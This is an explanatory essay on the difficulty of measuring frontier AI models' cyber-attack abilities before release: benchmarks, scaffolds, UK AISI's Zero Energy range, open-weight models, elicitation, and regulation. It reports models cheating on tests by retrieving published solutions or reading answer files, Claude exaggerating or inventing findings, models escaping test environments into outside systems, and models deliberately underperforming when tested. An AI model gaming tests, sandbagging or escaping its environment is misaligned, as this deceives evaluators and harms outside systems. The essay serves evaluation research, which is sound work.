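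Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. In the accompanying system card, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated all of the company's hacking tests. The model had solved about 100% of Cybench within 30 attempts per task and 66% of CyberGym in a single attempt. Internal testing had also shown abilities that these tests did not capture, including some that Anthropic had not expected until later.

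If a model solves every task in a test, the result doesn't show the upper limit of its ability. A near-perfect score also doesn't show how reliable the model is if a task counts as solved when any of 30 attempts succeeds, since the model would probably get credit even for a task it solves only one time in seven.

David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks useless. Slater thinks evaluators are still "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

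Anthropic also had evidence that its standard scaffold could limit the model's performance. On one automated test of AI research skills, the model scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. But Anthropic's safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking at any level, so no hacking score could have triggered stricter requirements by itself. The company responded by promising harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

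Opus 4.6 later turned out to be very good at finding flaws, but it rarely managed to exploit them in Anthropic's Firefox tests, ExploitBench or ExploitGym. A reader of the system card could not have predicted either from the Cybench score. Anthropic's remark about abilities beyond the tests was more informative than the score, but too vague to use as an estimate.

### An espionage campaign with an ordinary coding agent

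In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected that September. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. According to Anthropic, AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The group's scaffold divided attacks into small tasks and relied mostly on common open-source security tools rather than custom malware.

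Anthropic's account focuses on the coding agent, not on a single model with a published score, so no release assessment can be compared directly with it. The closest measurement is probably the Incalmo study, in which Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's public models at the time, failed on most simulated networks until conventional software carried out its plans. An evaluator who saw only the results without that software would have had little reason to expect the campaign.

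Security researchers questioned the report. Kevin Beaumont criticised it for omitting indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Without them, outsiders could not check much of the story. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica he found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Other critics compared the campaign to earlier attacks with automated hacking tools, which also save labour without giving attackers new abilities. Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

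The 80–90% figure is also a poor measure of skill, even if it is accurate. Scanning machines and sorting stolen data take a lot of work, while choosing the targets and deciding when to go further may take only a few minutes. Anthropic conceded that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign is fairly good evidence that skilled people could use an ordinary coding agent to speed up real attacks, but much weaker evidence that the model could have carried them out for someone unskilled.

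Later evidence from real systems came in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and broke into outside systems. Ziegler told Johnson that these incidents show what the strongest models can do.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI expected its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, to challenge models for some time. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. In earlier ranges, UK AISI planted a weak route for models to find. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no such route, so a model has to find its own way in.

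On December 1, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range the first time UK AISI used it. The models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
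| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares passing a test with building one. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need.

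Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

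UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve results further, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its successful runs would have failed under the 50-million-token limit that UK AISI used in its study of long runs.

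The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, since UK AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A retest of GPT-5.6 Sol with a much larger budget and a better scaffold would show whether the Astra models had a new ability or were more reliable at something GPT-5.6 Sol could already do.

Several features of the test made it easier than an attack on a real company. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker with a foothold inside the network. The next version will have separate tests for starting outside and inside the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the range had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding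 to alerts. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. This may have helped the models by giving them less to search, or hindered them by giving them fewer ways in. Unlike most real attackers, the models had no internet access.

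UK AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result measures what the models can do, which is probably much more than an ordinary customer can get from them. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models past their safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also vets users who want broader access.

OpenAI's assessment was not too low in this case. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model reached "Critical", its top risk level for hacking. A model can reach that level by, for example, devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and UK AISI considers its results consistent with that rating.

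Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra appears to contradict this. The model solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges but none in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". Irregular used real products with their production defences, while UK AISI used a simulated network that followed many good security practices but had an accidental opening.

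Pre-release tests also leave little time to try different scaffolds. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a week before OpenAI published the model's system card. A run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median would have taken almost half of the testing period, and testers couldn't have learned much from it until it finished.

### What changed between the results

| Model | Earlier result | Later result | What changed |
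|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low score on puzzle games | Score three times as high | Two scaffold settings |
| GPT-5 | About level with o3 | Well ahead of earlier models in XBOW's system | Scaffold and tasks |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attacks completed | 6 of 10 | Model version |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking tests saturated | Good at finding flaws, poor at exploiting them | Harder tasks |
| Claude models of 2025 | 3 of 40 simulated networks, plain set-up | Break-ins at a few real organisations | Scaffold, human skill and targets |
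| OpenAI models on Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | Model |

Only the first row changes the scaffold alone, and it isn't about hacking. The Zero Energy result mainly shows that UK AISI's forecast for the next models was too low, which is a different error from underestimating a model it had already tested. Better elicitation can correct the second error, but it can't reveal skills that a developer has not yet trained into a model.

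### Scores that are too high

Some test results overstate what a model can do, because the model finds the answer without doing the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit in which the AI security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks. The tasks came from past competitions, so solutions to many of them were online, and the models could search the web. An AI judge read every transcript, and a program looked for signs of cheating that the judge had missed. The judge then re-examined any disagreements, and a human reviewer settled those that remained.

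On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's files. Excluding those passes, the average fell to 26.1%. The most inflated score was about five times what it was without cheating, and only one model never cheated.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of this, because Dreadnode had not forbidden the models to search for solutions in the baseline test. It then added an explicit ban and, in a third round, a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. The share of runs with any attempt to cheat fell from 33.0% in the baseline to 8.5% in the third round. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the prompts increased cheating for four. The models also shifted from searching the web to probing the test environment.

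These rates depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier audit by NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs. Web search could not have helped on Zero Energy, which had no internet access and no published solution. The honest score may also be too low, because a model that looks up an answer might have solved the task without it. Still, Kouremetis points out that Anthropic reported its near-perfect Cybench score for Opus 4.6 without a cheating audit. That score could be too high even though the system card as a whole understated what the model could do.

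Cheating matters even more when a few difficult tasks determine the estimate. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks before release and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if tasks on which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

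Tests built on old flaws can inflate a model's score even if it doesn't cheat, because it may have read about those flaws in training. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memory may explain some of the difference, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, and the two scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed. The perfect score could therefore partly reflect memory and still understate the model's ability, because the original test may have been too easy to measure it fully.

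### Models that nobody can recall

When a company learns that it has underestimated a model, it can usually tighten the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. None of this works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users can remove its safeguards, run it where nobody can monitor them and keep improving their scaffolds for as long as they like. A developer that releases the weights therefore needs to consider what the model might do in the best scaffold anyone will build for it later.

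UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 separate hacking tasks. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives the network comparison less weight because it has only a few such simulated networks.

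UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past this. Price may widen the difference between tests and later use. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on the company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the extra attempts may not make up the difference.

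If the same lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will match even the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

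## How evaluators try to match what later users will do

When a model fails a test, evaluators can conclude that later users couldn't succeed with it either only if they had every advantage those users will have. The main advantages are a model that doesn't refuse, a good scaffold, a large budget, knowledge of hacking and the means to train the model further. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. For example, testing a model for a week without letting it run code reveals little about what it could do in an hour if it could run code.

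Later users also outnumber evaluators. Suppose each new scaffold has a 2% chance of bringing out an ability that the earlier ones missed. An evaluator who tries five scaffolds has about a 10% chance of seeing the ability. If 200 outsiders each try a scaffold of their own, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of them sees it. Real outsiders copy one another, so they would try fewer distinct scaffolds, but only one has to succeed and publish the scaffold for others to use it.

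Evaluators therefore have to decide which users to match. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, observes that developers' safety frameworks mostly consider attackers with little skill. The frameworks generally don't discuss what expert, well-funded groups could do with a model. The Forum thinks such groups may gain less from AI at first, but acknowledges that they could cause great harm. Planning for unskilled attackers makes testing cheaper, but it is risky if experts later publish their scaffolds, as the developers of Incalmo did.

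### Removing refusals

Testing a version of the model without safeguards rules out refusals as the reason for a low score. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test hacking ability at three points. They test before adding safeguards to measure the model's maximum ability, afterwards to see how well the safeguards work, and again close to release, since later training may have made the model more capable.

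How much this reveals depends on the subject. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b never refused in the company's hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to be better at biology beat the human experts' baseline.

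Removing safeguards takes little computing power, but only the developer of a closed model can supply a version without them, so outside evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. Results without safeguards overstate what an ordinary customer can get from the model, as in UK AISI's Zero Energy tests.

### More scaffolds and bigger budgets

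Trying several scaffolds helps evaluators avoid blaming the model for a fault in one of them, but it makes results somewhat harder to compare. NAAIMES recommends grading every model's answers the same way but not always using the same prompt, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' elicitation methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

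Tuning the set-up honestly also leaves fewer tasks for the final score. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for improving the set-up and 20–30% for the final score. With 40 tasks, the final score would be based on only eight to twelve, so each task would change it by about 8 to 13 percentage points. Writing more tasks reduces this problem, but good hacking tasks take a long time to build.

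A large token budget rules out the possibility that a model failed only because it ran out of tokens. Running UK AISI's set of hacking tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt costs roughly $3,600 per model. A government institute can afford that, but each additional scaffold adds the same cost again, so testing four would cost over $14,000. Even then, the tests would not cover every token budget or scaffold a later user might try.

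### Working with experts

People can supply knowledge a model lacks or notice a promising result it missed. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to test this. In red-team exercises, security specialists work directly with the model to look for dangerous abilities. In controlled trials, researchers compare people who use the model with people who use other resources, such as a search engine.

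Both methods can show that a model is dangerous in skilled hands even if it fails alone. But they are slow and expensive, so developers can't easily repeat them for every new version. The results also depend on who takes part. A trial with beginners doesn't show what an expert could achieve with the same model, and an expert's success may owe more to the expert than to the model.

### Reading the failed runs

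An evaluator can often learn more from reading a few failed runs than from doing many more runs. NAAIMES recommends looking for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, and sorting the failures by cause. When there are too many runs to read, software can search them for typical refusal phrases, or another model can review them. Evaluators should check that model's judgements against human judgements on a sample of runs.

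Sometimes the fault lies with the provider, which may run a compressed version of the model to save money or configure it incorrectly. The average score alone won't reveal this. NAAIMES suggests first comparing results on a few tasks with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

UK AISI's researchers share experiments that did not work so that colleagues don't repeat them. Its elicitation checklist also includes finding and fixing egregious failures. This can rule out many trivial explanations for a low score, but only those the reviewer recognises. A model that recognises a test could also underperform deliberately, and its transcripts may show no sign of this.

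### OpenAI's worst-case study

Users who download an open-weight model can train it further, and prompting alone can't match that in a pre-release test. Before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained one copy of the larger model, GPT-OSS-120b, to be as good as possible at hacking and another to be as good as possible at biology.

Wallace and colleagues were unusually specific about the attacker they had in mind, who has technical expertise, can collect suitable training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own most effective training techniques, so few outsiders could have done the training better.

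The extra training made little difference to hacking performance. The trained copy scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but within the margin of error. It scored below o3, which was one of OpenAI's two most capable released models at the time and the only comparison model in the hacking tests. On the company's five cyber ranges, every model scored zero without hints, so the ranges were too hard to show which model was better.

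Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the scores, including having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. From repeated attempts, they estimated that solving 75% of the professional tasks would take 367 attempts per task. They think a well-funded attacker might manage this when searching open-source code in private, but that so many failures would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

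OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below its "High" risk level for hacking, and GPT-OSS did no better than o3 even after further training. This gave OpenAI some reason to think that GPT-OSS was below that level too. But the argument depends on o3 having been measured well. If o3 could do much more in a better scaffold, doing no better than o3 is weaker evidence that GPT-OSS is below the "High" level.

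The failed runs are another reason for caution. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled tools, ignored useful hints and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of this to weak general ability as an agent, which GPT-OSS had already received extensive training to improve. That is plausible, but a scaffold can also help a model manage time and tools, and the study used only basic scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite the Incalmo study as evidence that more elaborate scaffolds can improve results.

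They also concede that their training data was fairly small and included no real-world zero-days. The tests were similarly limited to practice puzzles and simulated networks. In April 2026, AISLE's simple scanner showed some of what the training data and tests left out. With it, GPT-OSS-120b found the known FreeBSD flaw in all three runs and recognised the repaired code every time, without further training.

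This doesn't refute OpenAI's conclusion, because spotting a flaw in source code is a different task from completing an attack. OpenAI's overall claim was also about *added* risk, meaning how much more dangerous GPT-OSS was than the open-weight models already available. An ability those models shared would not count as added risk, however serious it was.

The study offers little evidence for that claim in hacking, because it compared GPT-OSS with other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) only in biology. In AISLE's first study, GPT-OSS-120b fully explained the subtle OpenBSD flaw and Kimi K2 explained it only in part. The models may therefore differ in hacking ability, but each had a single try, so the result could easily be luck. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the other open-weight models any extra training, so they may have underestimated what people could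 already do with them.

Wallace and colleagues recognise a further weakness in judging each release only by its added risk. If ten successive releases each raise the best open-weight score by three percentage points, every developer can call its contribution small, although together they have added 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total risk as well.

### Models with a hidden ability

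OpenAI's extra training may have achieved little because GPT-OSS had little more hacking skill to bring out, or because the method failed to bring out skill that was there. Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so these explanations are hard to tell apart. Researchers therefore test elicitation methods by hiding a known ability in a model and checking how much of it a method recovers.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform at their full level only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is then the target for attempts to recover the ability without it.

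In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% with the password and 10% without it. If an elicitation method raises the score without the password to 50%, it has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80%.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the whole ability. Training on one kind of task could also recover abilities hidden on other kinds, including some with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples and could only grade the model's answers, they still often recovered the ability, but less reliably.

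For *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues built models with hidden abilities, some more resistant to elicitation than others. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability, but directly steering the models' internal activity did not. On a programming task, only further training recovered it in the more resistant models. The researchers therefore recommend further training wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

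The results suggest that an evaluator who relies on prompts alone could miss nearly all of a model's hidden ability. They are weaker evidence of how much unused hacking skill ordinary models have. The researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it themselves, and the tasks were far shorter than a long attack on a network. Evaluators may also be unable to obtain good examples if a model is more capable than they are.

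Even so, evaluators could use such a model to check their own methods. An evaluator who can't recover a hacking skill known to be present has little basis for saying that another model lacks it.

### What developers promise

Developers' frameworks are clearer about which abilities require stronger safeguards than about how hard testers must look for them. The Frontier Model Forum lists its members' thresholds for hacking as they stood in January 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

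The Forum also lists an entry for Anthropic, covering the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. But in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had no formal threshold for hacking. None of the three entries specifies a test score, a budget or a number of attempts. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement in interpreting words such as "significant".

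The frameworks contain some general instructions on elicitation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what the expected attacker could get from the model. It also requires a new assessment if a significant change in deployment makes the old one inapplicable. A better scaffold published by an outsider would not obviously count as such a change.

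Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, testers were to assume that attackers might steal the model or get past its safeguards, and to allow for scaffolds, further training and expert prompts. Six months of accumulated progress in elicitation was a reason for a full new assessment, because an old test result can go out of date even if nobody has built a much larger model.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. This provides a kind of margin, but the framework doesn't specify how large it should be.

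### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what the Code requires of companies that sign it. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art, and it must match both what likely attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model. The methods mentioned in the summary include more computing power per task, scaffolds, tools and further training.

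The "state of the art" standard sets no fixed amount of effort. It can become more demanding as methods improve, which is useful in a field that changes every few months, but it also leaves room for argument over whether a particular company has done enough. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The Code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Companies choose its size. They must update their assessment if they have reason to think it no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or can use more computing power. They must also report again on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. *Safety Security Framework*, METR's example document for companies following the Code, has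 separate sections on margins and reassessment.

Of the published rules compared here, only the Code combines a required effort, a margin and a retest, but companies may choose another way to comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them were to begin only in August 2026. There has been little time, then, to see how strictly the Commission will interpret "state of the art".

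### American guidance and a classified test

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its January 2025 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers misuse in general. A later draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until the end of March 2026. Neither requires a developer to make a particular effort, keep a margin or retest a model.

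The international guidance from NAAIMES builds on the second NIST draft and gives more detail on elicitation, but tests of agents are outside its scope. It says many of its practices apply to those tests anyway, and refers evaluators elsewhere for questions such as scaffold design. Nearly all serious hacking tests now involve agents, so the guidance is least complete for the tests in which the choice of scaffold matters most.

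The US government also has a classified process. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

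Thirty days would be much better than the four UK AISI had to test GPT-6.2 Astra. But the order doesn't specify how hard testers must try, whether they should allow a margin, or whether they must retest a model after release. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Unlike the benchmarks and thresholds, the framework is not classified, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the government had still not published it as of September 10.

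It makes sense to keep the test tasks secret, because developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen and a realistic hacking test might help attackers. Even secret tasks can become too easy. The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". The government could publish the budget, the number of scaffolds and the rules for retesting while keeping the tasks secret.

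In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently. This would take more time and money, but the centres could examine the failed runs and try scaffolds that the government's testers had not considered.

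## Whether an upper limit can be estimated

Better elicitation can raise the known minimum of what a model can do. A developer deciding whether to release the model would also like to know the maximum hacking ability that any later user will draw out of it. Statistics, fuzzing research and older industries such as nuclear power offer ways to estimate this limit or argue for one. Most of these methods work only if later users do roughly what the evaluators did.

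### After 30 failures

Suppose a model fails a hacking task 30 times in a row. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which so long a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After 30 failures, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. At that rate, somebody who makes 50 attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.905^50). The failures therefore rule out that the model usually succeeds, but a patient attacker might still be able to use it.

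A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of failures. The table shows how slowly the limit falls.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 50 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

UK AISI paid roughly $10 an attempt for its long runs. At that price, 3,000 attempts at a single task would cost $30,000, and doing the same for all 71 tasks in its suite would cost over $2 million.

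Even these limits are too low if the attempts resemble each other. If all 30 attempts are effectively identical, their failures count as only one, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 95% on the success rate.

### What fuzzing researchers estimate

A fuzzer that runs for a week without a crash raises the same problem. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. The security researcher running the test decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

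Böhme proposed borrowing a method from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest will miss many species, but the number of species that turn up only once is a clue to how many were missed. If nearly every insect collected belongs to a species seen many times, the next one probably will too, but a new species is more likely if many have turned up only once. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces this idea to studies of animal populations by Fisher, Corbet and Williams, and to later work by the statistician I. J. Good.

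Good developed the estimate with Alan Turing, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* connects it to their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is new is

*f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of observations so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. In fuzzing, an observation is one input, and its kind is whatever the program does in response, such as the path it takes through the code.

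If a fuzzer has tried 100,000 inputs and seen 12 behaviours exactly once, the estimate is 12/100,000, or 0.012%. It would take about 8,300 more inputs, on average, to see something new. If nothing has crashed so far, a crash would itself be new behaviour, so 0.012% is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. (The shortcut above gives a lower limit for crashes alone, 0.003%, but says nothing about how much of the program's other behaviour the fuzzer has yet to see.)

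*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tried this on a week-long AFL run that found no crashes in libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had reached 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was below one in a million.

Related formulas estimate the total number of paths. Böhme's figures at 24 hours imply a total of about 5,200, which would mean AFL had already found 98% of them. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, so the estimated total was too low, but only by about 4%.

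The fuzzer AFL learns from coverage feedback, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises over time, but the standard formulas for residual risk assume that this chance stays constant. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that these formulas substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The paper offers new formulas that account for the learning.

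The estimate can also be too high, because a single input may reach hundreds of new pieces of code and the simple formula counts each one separately. In an invented example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the formula gives a "probability" of more than 10 after 100 inputs. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached something no other input reached. Three of the 100 did, so their estimate is 3%. On real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth of the simple formula's.

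In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues were still planning experiments to find out when estimates of a fuzzer's maximum reach become reliable (*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*). They noted that existing estimates tend to be too low. They plan to include artificial programs with a known maximum, because nobody can check an estimate against the true maximum of a real program.

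For AI models, a more basic assumption fails. Böhme writes that the statistics apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines reachable code relative to a particular fuzzer. In the FFmpeg tests described earlier, AFL without coverage feedback found crashes only when it started from a valid file. A low estimate from a run with an empty file could have been accurate for that set-up without showing that starting from a valid file would lead to crashes.

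A new scaffold counts as a new tool because it changes the information the model gets and the actions it can try. An estimate made with the old scaffold therefore does not carry over to the new one. The estimate also covers only the flaws that the automatic check can detect.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in a small test, but with millions of users it will sometimes comply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to forecast such rare failures. The method measures the probability that each test request produces the unwanted answer, even when that probability is tiny, and tracks how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases.

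Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to fall by the same factor each time *n* is multiplied by ten. They fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

In an invented example, the most effective of 100 requests works one time in a million, and the most effective of 1,000 works one time in a thousand. The exponent has halved, from 10^−6 to 10^−3. If it keeps halving, the forecast is:

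| Number of different requests | Success rate of the most effective one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |

An evaluator who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main tests, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

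These are good results for predicting what happens when more people make the same kinds of request. But the experiments tested single answers, not long hacking attempts, and most measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests came from the same source as the test requests. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model and that they did not study this.

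Later work has the same limitation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably forecast the risk from the other 70%. But the set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, so the two parts were very similar.

### Extending a budget curve

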